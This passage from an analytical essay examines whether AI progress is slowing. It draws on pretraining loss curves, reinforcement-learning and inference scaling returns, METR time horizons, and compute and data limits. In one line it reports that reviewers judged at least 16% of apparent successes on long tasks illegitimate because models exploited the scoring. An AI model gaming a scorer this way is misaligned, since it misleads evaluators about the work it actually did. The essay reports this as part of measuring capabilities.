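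His models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, though, and a model a hundred times as large tends to be better at everything. So a strong correlation across such different sizes doesn't rule out that one company moved its own large models towards code in 2026.

No single artefact seems large enough to produce the whole break. Its size could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Why the loss started falling again

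The simplest explanation is that OpenAI went back to larger training runs. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem with a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once large runs worked again, OpenAI could use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime to scale up several times in quick succession.

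There was enough time for a large pretraining run between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, since gw estimates that the two are five or six months apart and that the largest runs take three or four months. The claim that OpenAI failed for two years is weaker, because it rests on analysts' reports that gw treats as common knowledge.

But larger runs alone can hardly explain the fall. If roughly ten times the compute lowered GPT-4.5's loss by 0.028, a fall of 0.12 would take more than four further tenfold increases at the same rate, or over 10,000 times the compute, and nobody had that much hardware. Unless GPT-4.5 was an unusually wasteful run, OpenAI must also have found ways to make its models learn more from each operation. This is consistent with gw's account, which includes two years of accumulated research.

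Better data is a good candidate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 on public data from each of those years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because models trained on different text can't be compared fairly by their loss. Newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

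Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and they suspect that carefully selecting data helps small models most. A large network has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. The experiment also ends before the break. It shows that data can have an effect this large, but doesn't establish that data was the cause at OpenAI in 2026.

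AI systems may have helped too. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in training data look like the kind that automated researchers could find by training small models on different selections of text and keeping whichever selection worked best. If AI systems did help, that would matter a great deal for the future, because their help should grow as the models improve. But the main evidence that they helped is the timing, which the return to larger runs explains equally well.

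More data points will help distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI was catching up after two lost years, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its spare hardware and its backlog of ideas. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the steep fall should continue or get steeper. In November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown, since the internal model was even better than GPT-6.2 Astra, but the record covers only nine months.

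Measured ability has not yet accelerated to match the faster fall. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index changes slope at the same time. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores without a change in loss. They say such gains may have kept the indices rising during OpenAI's flat years, so that better pretraining in 2026 continued the trend instead of speeding it up.

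Pretraining still seems to matter for what models can do. Ivanov found that the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year on the Epoch index, and that open models at a fixed loss improved by 6.9 points a year, about half as much. The other half of the improvement was associated with lower loss. If the same is true at the leading companies, a permanent halt in pretraining would slow progress considerably but not stop it. However, the loss doesn't show which abilities will come next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

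### The missing compute axis

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's figures as rare evidence from a company that keeps its models closed. He thought pretraining had never stalled and had only become boring as attention moved to reinforcement learning. But he wanted to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted the loss only against time, so the returns to compute are unknown.

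The table shows two hypothetical developers whose models' loss follows the same formula, loss = 0.5 + 0.4·C^(−0.15), where C is compute. One developer quadruples its compute every year. The other doesn't increase the size of its training runs for two years, then catches up.

| Year | Compute, steady developer | Loss | Compute, paused developer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.900 |
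| 1 | 4 | 0.825 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.764 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.714 | 64 | 0.714 |

Plotted against time, the second developer's loss seems to stall and then fall steeply, although both developers are on the same curve when loss is plotted against compute. OpenAI's real curve could be misleading in the opposite way, because its steep fall would be a poor return if the company multiplied its compute a thousandfold in 2026.

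Raschka is right that pretraining had not reached a permanent limit. The figures don't support his stronger view that it never stalled, at least for OpenAI's main models. They also don't show how much the recovery cost.

A disclosure from Anthropic partly fills the gap. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling laws. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations each, and many used far less. Each of these models therefore used at most about five times the usual estimate of GPT-4's compute. If the compute of leading models had kept growing fourfold every year, as it had before, it would have reached 64 times GPT-4's after three years.

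At least one leading company has improved its models with far less growth in compute than a fixed scaling law would require. This is consistent with diminishing returns, because a better method moves the company to a different curve. But a forecast based on the old curve and the size of the next data centre would have been too pessimistic about Claude.

### Anthropic's curve

McCandlish's statement accompanied Anthropic's release of data on 4 December 2026. In response to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who was also first author of the 2020 paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The losses cover models from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 describes a large drop in loss for the November model and a clear jump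 in ability over Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

The two companies' loss values can't be compared directly because each company tests on its own code, and any model would have a low loss on a codebase full of standard, repetitive passages. The tokenizers may differ too. A loss of 0.8 at one company could therefore be better or worse than 0.9 at the other.

oaoage reports that only the slopes are comparable. Even that needs some care, because the loss has further to fall on code with more left to learn. It is safer to compare when the curves bend than how steep they are.

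According to METR's reading of the new data, as Techkoll reports it, the loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. Anthropic's progress was also uneven, and three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss.

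The steady fall in Anthropic's losses is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's flat years had causes particular to OpenAI. Anthropic used the same kind of network and much the same public text, so it should have stalled too if language models had reached a general limit in 2023. Anthropic might only have been catching up in those years, since it began later and we can't tell from its losses when, or whether, it drew level with OpenAI. That would explain why its losses fell before 2026, but not why both companies' losses then continued to fall.

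## Returns from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, yet its models got much better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and letting models reason longer before they answer. Both methods also have diminishing returns.

### Ability without a lower loss

Kaplan points out that developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, so that later stage does not affect it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The table uses an earlier fit of the index by Epoch AI, so its scores differ slightly.

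| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 128 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 147 |

OpenAI gained 9 points by pretraining a much larger model, GPT-4.5, and about twice as many with o3, whose base model was no better than GPT-4o's. Reinforcement learning also took far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that o3's reinforcement learning used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, whereas GPT-4.5's pretraining probably used several times as much as GPT-4o's. This comparison overstates o3's advantage, though, because o3 also uses much more compute on every answer.

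Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, and later training as the stage that lets the model draw on it. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in 20 attempts. It must already have the necessary knowledge, but it usually starts with the wrong approach. Reinforcement learning makes the successful kind of reasoning more likely, so the model may succeed on most first attempts. It also makes long reasoning more productive, because the model gets better at checking its work and trying other approaches.

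### A ceiling that depends on the method

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured how these gains grow with compute, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). In the main experiments, a model attempted each mathematics problem 16 times, and the training program compared each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts were right, each right one scored 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The program then adjusted the model to make it more likely to reason as it had in the better attempts.

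If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets a mix of successes and failures in only about 15% of its sets of 16 attempts. At a success rate of 50% it almost always gets a mix, and at 99% the chance falls back to about 15%. This is one reason to expect progress to be slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end.

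Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve of that kind:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) before that training starts. A is the asymptote, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

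| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain if B = 1 | Share of the total gain if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |

Well past the midpoint, the remaining gap to the ceiling falls as a power law in compute, with exponent B. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues measured a B of about 2 for their best recipe, so each doubling of compute cut the gap to roughly a quarter. In pretraining, the exponents for compute are about 0.05 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning therefore approached its ceiling quickly in these experiments, and the height of the ceiling mattered more than the speed of the approach.

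Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, of which the researchers held out 1,000 for testing. For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the results up to 100,000. The actual results closely matched the prediction. Three repetitions of a shorter run gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

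They also varied the method one choice at a time.

| Choice | Ceiling | Speed of approach |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | – |
| Newer formulas for updating the parameters | Much higher | – |
| Room for 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each update | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Passed the small model's result with a sixth of the compute |
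| Generating new attempts without pausing for each update | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of rescaling the scores | About the same | About the same |

Rounding error can contribute to a plateau, so a plateau alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning has reached its limit. One program generates the attempts and another trains the model, and small rounding differences led the two to compute different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch was part of the reason the pass rate leveled off at 0.52.

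These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one design choice at a time from their finished recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Small experiments could also be misleading, because training with few problems per update looked better early on but fell behind later.

Each fitted ceiling applies to one model trained repeatedly on one set of problems. The study shows that gains from a fixed training recipe level off, and that researchers can often predict the ceiling. It leaves open how far reinforcement learning could go with better base models and a supply of new, harder problems.

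### What longer reasoning costs

Inference compute has a simpler curve. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, read the slopes off the charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, from about 20% to 80%. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

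accuracy ≈ 20% + 30% × log₁₀ x

Here x is the compute per problem, with the starting amount as 1. Doubling it adds 9 points anywhere on the line, but each doubling takes more compute than the one before. Going from 20% to 30% takes 1.15 extra units of compute, while going from 70% to 80% takes 54. The line would reach 100% at about 460 units, so the real curve has to bend before then.

A logarithmic curve would appear if problems differed enormously in how much reasoning they need. If 30% of them need between 1 and 10 units of compute, and another 30% need between 10 and 100, each tenfold increase in compute lets the model solve the same number of new problems.

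Ord found nearly the same slope for Anthropic's first reasoning model on another version of AIME, and a similar one for OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-1. For some combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80%, and for some the slope is worse.

Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. But it enabled them to use chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, and these longer chains produced most of the gain in performance. Unlike training, the longer reasoning has to be paid for every time someone uses the model.

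### Ord's argument that both scale poorly

In OpenAI's charts, the line for reinforcement learning rises half as steeply as the line for inference. A model therefore needs twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute as in inference compute to make the same gain. Ord combined this ratio with outside estimates of how inference compares with pretraining.

| Gain | Pretraining | Inference | Reinforcement learning |
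|---|---|---|---|
| A small step, such as from o1 to o3 | – | 3 times | 10 times |
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | – | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One generation, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The last row is the least certain, and Ord calls it an educated guess. The AIME figure has some independent support, since OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

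Developers could make such increases only because they started with so little reinforcement learning. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds to total training compute if pretraining stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning, compared with pretraining | Total training compute multiplies by |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 |
| From 1 to 10 times | 5.5 |
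| From 10 to 100 times | 9.2 |

In July 2025 xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord calculated that xAI would need a million times the total training compute to gain a full generation from there. It would have to replace each of the 200,000 processors in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and use five years of the world's electricity. In October 2025 he thought that a further tenfold increase in compute might still bring another jump beyond GPT-5, but that growth would no longer be cheap after that.

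That would leave inference as the remaining source of gains. Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford preprint of the same argument, that most future gains from this approach will require models to produce many times more reasoning tokens, at many times the cost per answer.

Ord's slopes describe how OpenAI's methods performed up to 2025, but Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that a better method can reach the same pass rate with less compute or raise the ceiling. A better base model can do this too, as the larger model showed by overtaking the smaller one with a sixth of the compute. Better pretraining therefore also increases the gains from each hour of reinforcement learning, whereas Ord's table treats the two separately.

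Pretraining has also recovered since Ord described it as stalled and inference as the only kind of scaling left. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026. Ord's arithmetic for reinforcement learning may still be right, but he was wrong to conclude that developers had no other way to scale.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the concern about running costs, using the costs of METR's software tasks. A reader commenting on the post suggests checking whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the length of the tasks. If a model does work that would take a person twice as long, and costs twice as much to run, its cost relative to hiring the person is unchanged, so costs are a problem for the trend only if they grow faster than task length.

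AIME also has a maximum score, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of its original chart. The thousandfold and millionfold figures could therefore be wrong by a large factor. But nobody has published evidence that reinforcement learning scales as well as pretraining when the method stays the same.

### The index and the time horizon

Ability has risen faster since 2024, when it should have slowed if returns were falling and nothing offset the fall. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the best index scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval for that ratio is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1, because only 17 models set a record in that period. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines beat a single line about 80% to 90% of the time. It didn't test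 a smooth exponential, which would have no break.

Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, five months after the fitted break. The method may explain part of that gap, because it fits two joined lines, which can't show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the best fit would get steeper before then. Some of the early rise also came from models without long reasoning, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

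WeirdML offers a better clue because progress on it did not speed up. Epoch AI found that a single straight line fitted that progress best. The test gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work. This fits the idea that the speed-up came from reinforcement learning and most benefited tasks that resemble the training tasks.

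The other long record is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, records how long they take, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve of the model's success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
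|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 9 minutes | 4 to 18 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes | 46 to 163 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

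The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and METR measured that model with a larger set of tasks. In January, Cotra expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway there within weeks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which multiplies it by seven each year. Under the older trend, it doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of a little over three each year.

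Between GPT-4o and o3, the time horizon grew tenfold while the loss stayed almost the same. Part of this jump may come from using task length as the scale, since Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems. This does not explain the later rise from half an hour to 12 hours.

### Measuring the strongest models

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, and several leading models of 2026 have no published horizon. If the 129-day trend had continued from Claude Opus 4.6, the best models would have reached about 60 hours by December 2026. Models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours would both complete nearly every task in the set, so METR couldn't have used it to detect a plateau at 20 hours.

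The long tasks have other weaknesses. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated completion times for the rest. Metavert reports that on such tasks reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the length of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short, but an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change the trend. The trend could be biased if METR happened to give the harder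 tasks to more skilled people, and METR's public data isn't enough to tell whether it did.

METR tried to extend the range in its fourth-quarter update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

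Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. Software can provide this for mathematics and code, but not for the choice of a research direction. If most of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, one would therefore expect weak results on judgement. These results also make the case for a plateau stronger for work that depends on judgement than for mathematics and code.

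Naam (2026) raises a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A large gap is unsurprising, since METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work and expects horizons to vary enormously between fields. A more serious problem is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short record, but if the difference lasts, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to useful work.

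### A one-time gain, or several

Reinforcement learning could raise ability quickly once and then add little more. In a thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that this had happened separately at each company. OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Because OpenAI set most of the records after 2024, its speed-up looked industry-wide.

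Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than other companies, though many people attribute the speed-up to AI systems that help with AI research. METR had just estimated, in a heavily redacted study, that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But nostalgebraist points out that each company has sped up only once, and that the leading edge has not doubled its pace a second time, to four times the original.

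Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its scores sped up. Perhaps it applied reinforcement learning on a large scale only later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads METR's chart of Anthropic's models differently, as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump would then come from the models' size, and only the faster growth afterwards would need another cause. The chart can't rule out any of these explanations, because it covers so few models and most of the underlying data is secret.

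The two explanations predict different futures. If AI systems are increasingly speeding up research, scores should rise faster and faster, including at OpenAI. If both companies each got a single gain from reinforcement learning, the lines should stay straight for a while, then flatten as further tenfold increases become too expensive. OpenAI's line had been roughly straight for about two years by November 2026, which gives some support to nostalgebraist. It hadn't yet flattened, though Ord's arithmetic suggested it might soon.

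### Why the loss broke its trend and the indices did not

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that better use of long outputs kept the indices rising while OpenAI's loss was flat. Their research note, published on 5 December, had less review than METR's reports. Techkoll adds that both indices allow long outputs, so models that use them well can score higher.

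Anthropic's record supports part of this. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased scores on the Epoch index with almost no change in loss. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130 and 142.

Invented numbers show what the explanation implies for OpenAI.

| Source of improvement | Index points in 2025 | Index points in 2026 |
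|---|---|---|
| Better base models | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Better use of long outputs | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

If base models started to contribute seven times as much and the total stayed the same, gains from long outputs must have shrunk. The recovery of pretraining would then have hidden diminishing returns to reinforcement learning. But the loss on OpenAI's code may matter less to the index than the table assumes, or the benefits may take time to appear. Researchers could find out by testing old and new models with the same short limit on output. If base models do contribute more, scores on that test should rise faster in 2026, as the loss falls faster.

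### Whether a series of S-curves can continue

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning each show falling returns, but together they have kept the indices rising. Ge and colleagues proved that S-curves can add up to a sustained rise if new ones keep arriving. The table shows a hypothetical index in which each new method eventually adds 10 points. The first three methods reach the midpoints of their S-curves in years 1, 3 and 5. One column includes only these three, and the other adds another method every two years.

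| Year | New methods continue | None after the third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 30 | 29 |
| 7 | 35 | 30 |
| 8 | 40 | 30 |

Nobody could tell the two apart from their scores up to year five, but by year seven progress in one of them has almost stopped. A long straight trend is therefore good evidence that new methods have arrived on time so far, but it gives little warning when the next one is missing. Researchers would do better to watch each method's curve separately, because a trend that depends on one method close to its ceiling is fragile even if the total is still rising steadily. By late 2026, pretraining loss was falling again, which had made OpenAI's progress less dependent on reinforcement learning.

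The trend continued after GPT-4.5 disappointed, so one disappointing model would not show that it had stopped. Stronger evidence would be a year in which new models from all the leading companies failed to beat their predecessors at the same cost per task, on tests where the best scores were still well below the maximum. If larger base models and new training recipes had also stopped raising the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, the cause would probably be the methods rather than a pause in spending.

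## How long growing inputs can offset falling returns

When each gain requires several times as much input as the last, progress stays steady only while inputs grow exponentially. Developers of language models have kept up that growth since 2020, mostly by spending more. They can probably afford one or two more tenfold increases in training compute by 2030, whereas growth at the past rate would bring nearly three. More efficient methods could make up the difference, especially if AI systems help to find them.

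### Money and chips

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining growth in compute comes from better AI chips, whose performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

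Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. By October 2026, they planned to spend a total of as much as $740 billion that year, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. If chips improve at the usual rate, an 80% rise in spending buys about 2.7 times as much new computing power. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, though it grew about sixfold in 2023.

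Training compute has therefore grown about twice as fast as the recent supply of chips, which is possible only if the leading developers keep taking a larger share of that supply. They still have room to do so, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But a developer that used 12% of the world's AI compute would use almost all of it within three years if its share doubled every year.

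Longer training runs have also increased training compute, but they are near their limit. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and expects the longest runs to reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer does better to start later with better chips and methods. If training time stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

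Nobody has published a budget for 2030, so the table covers several possible budgets. The calculations assume that chips keep improving by 49% a year, that one developer triples its share of the world's compute, and that its largest training run uses a fixed fraction of that share.

| Annual spending in 2030 | New compute bought (2026 = 1) | Largest training run (2026 = 1) | Tenfold increases |
|---|---|---|---|
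| $740 billion, as in 2026 | 5 | 15 | 1.2 |
| $1.5 trillion | 10 | 30 | 1.5 |
| $3 trillion | 20 | 60 | 1.8 |
| $31 trillion | 210 | 625 | 2.8 |

The last row shows what fivefold annual growth would require, and $31 trillion is roughly the whole output of the US economy. On these assumptions, the current trends can't continue through 2030, as Epoch AI writes they appear set to, unless developers move a lot of compute from other uses into a single run. Chips left over from earlier years would raise the figures somewhat, mostly in the first row. If spending then stayed flat, cheaper chips alone would provide another tenfold increase about every six years.

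The hardware to train a model with ten times Grok 4's training compute already exists. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Running at 40% of its peak speed for nine months, it could do about 28 times Grok 4's training compute. Meta's Hyperion site, which should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could do about 70 times Grok 4's training compute at the same percentage of peak speed and in the same time.

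A hundredfold increase would more than halve the loss above the floor under either fit of the Chinchilla formula, but Ord thought reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase for one more full generation.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect the length of tasks that models can complete. Compute and task length both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, task length would double about every year instead of every seven months. The model assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute, so it can't be used to test that possibility.

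How much of this developers can pay for will depend on their revenue. In the spring of 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. That growth would cover a training bill that rises 3.5-fold a year. But Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier.

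### Electricity and text

The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build. If chips became no more efficient, a site with 100 times the compute would need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average US electricity use. More efficient chips will reduce the power needed, and developers can spread a training run over several sites. Local opposition may cause longer delays than the power supply. American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

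Text is the only one of these inputs with a roughly fixed stock. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, give or take a factor of three, and that developers would have used it all by some point between 2026 and 2032. The Living Library's summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the same range of dates.

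Under the Chinchilla recipe, using 100 times the compute requires ten times the text. A developer that now trains on 30 trillion tokens would then need 300 trillion, so the text would run out at about the same point as the money. The text could run out sooner, because Patel and Han note that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text for their size as the recipe specifies. Developers do this because smaller models are cheaper to run.

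Running out of text would end the gains from adding more of it, but the remaining gains may be small. By the original Chinchilla formula, limited data would add only 0.036 to the loss of a network trained on 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla itself. However, the formula may not hold for that much data, and small reductions in loss can matter a great deal to users.

Developers also train models on synthetic text, which is text written by other models. According to The Living Library, mixing it with real text can speed up training, but the resulting models do no better than those trained on good real text. Pretraining on synthetic text alone has not yet proved a full substitute for using real text.

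### Getting more from the same compute

Halving the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the size of the data centre. In the experiment by Patel and Han, six years of improvement in datasets cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The designs ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the newest, its makers searched the whole web and trained a classifier to pick out text that improves a model.

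The two gains were nearly independent, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The 2019 dataset was big enough for even the largest runs, which needed only about 6 billion tokens under the Chinchilla recipe, so most of the gain from data presumably came from better text rather than more of it.

Grok 4 used 50 million times as much compute as these runs, and both results could differ at that scale. Strict filtering leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger, less filtered collection. The experiment probably understates the benefit of the newer designs, because much of the research behind them went into keeping very large runs stable. The tests were also too easy to show whether the same savings apply to long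 tasks or difficult reasoning.

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. If it can't extend the stock of text, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because developers can select from a fixed collection only so many times. They say they have no particular reason to expect this.

If efficiency grows 1.9-fold a year and compute grows fivefold, a developer's effective compute grows 9.5-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow 3.8-fold a year to make up for it, about twice as fast as it did from 2019 to 2025.

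### Whether AI can supply the missing research

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam argues against the idea that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway loop, with each generation building a better successor faster than the last. He thinks better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace of progress, because ideas get harder to find and keeping up takes exponentially more resources. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as current data suggest to sustain itself. He still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies, so his argument gives little support to a plateau.

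Naam also wrote, in September 2026, that there were no signs of acceleration. Six weeks later METR found some. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main results:

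- On tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.
- On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers.
- AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

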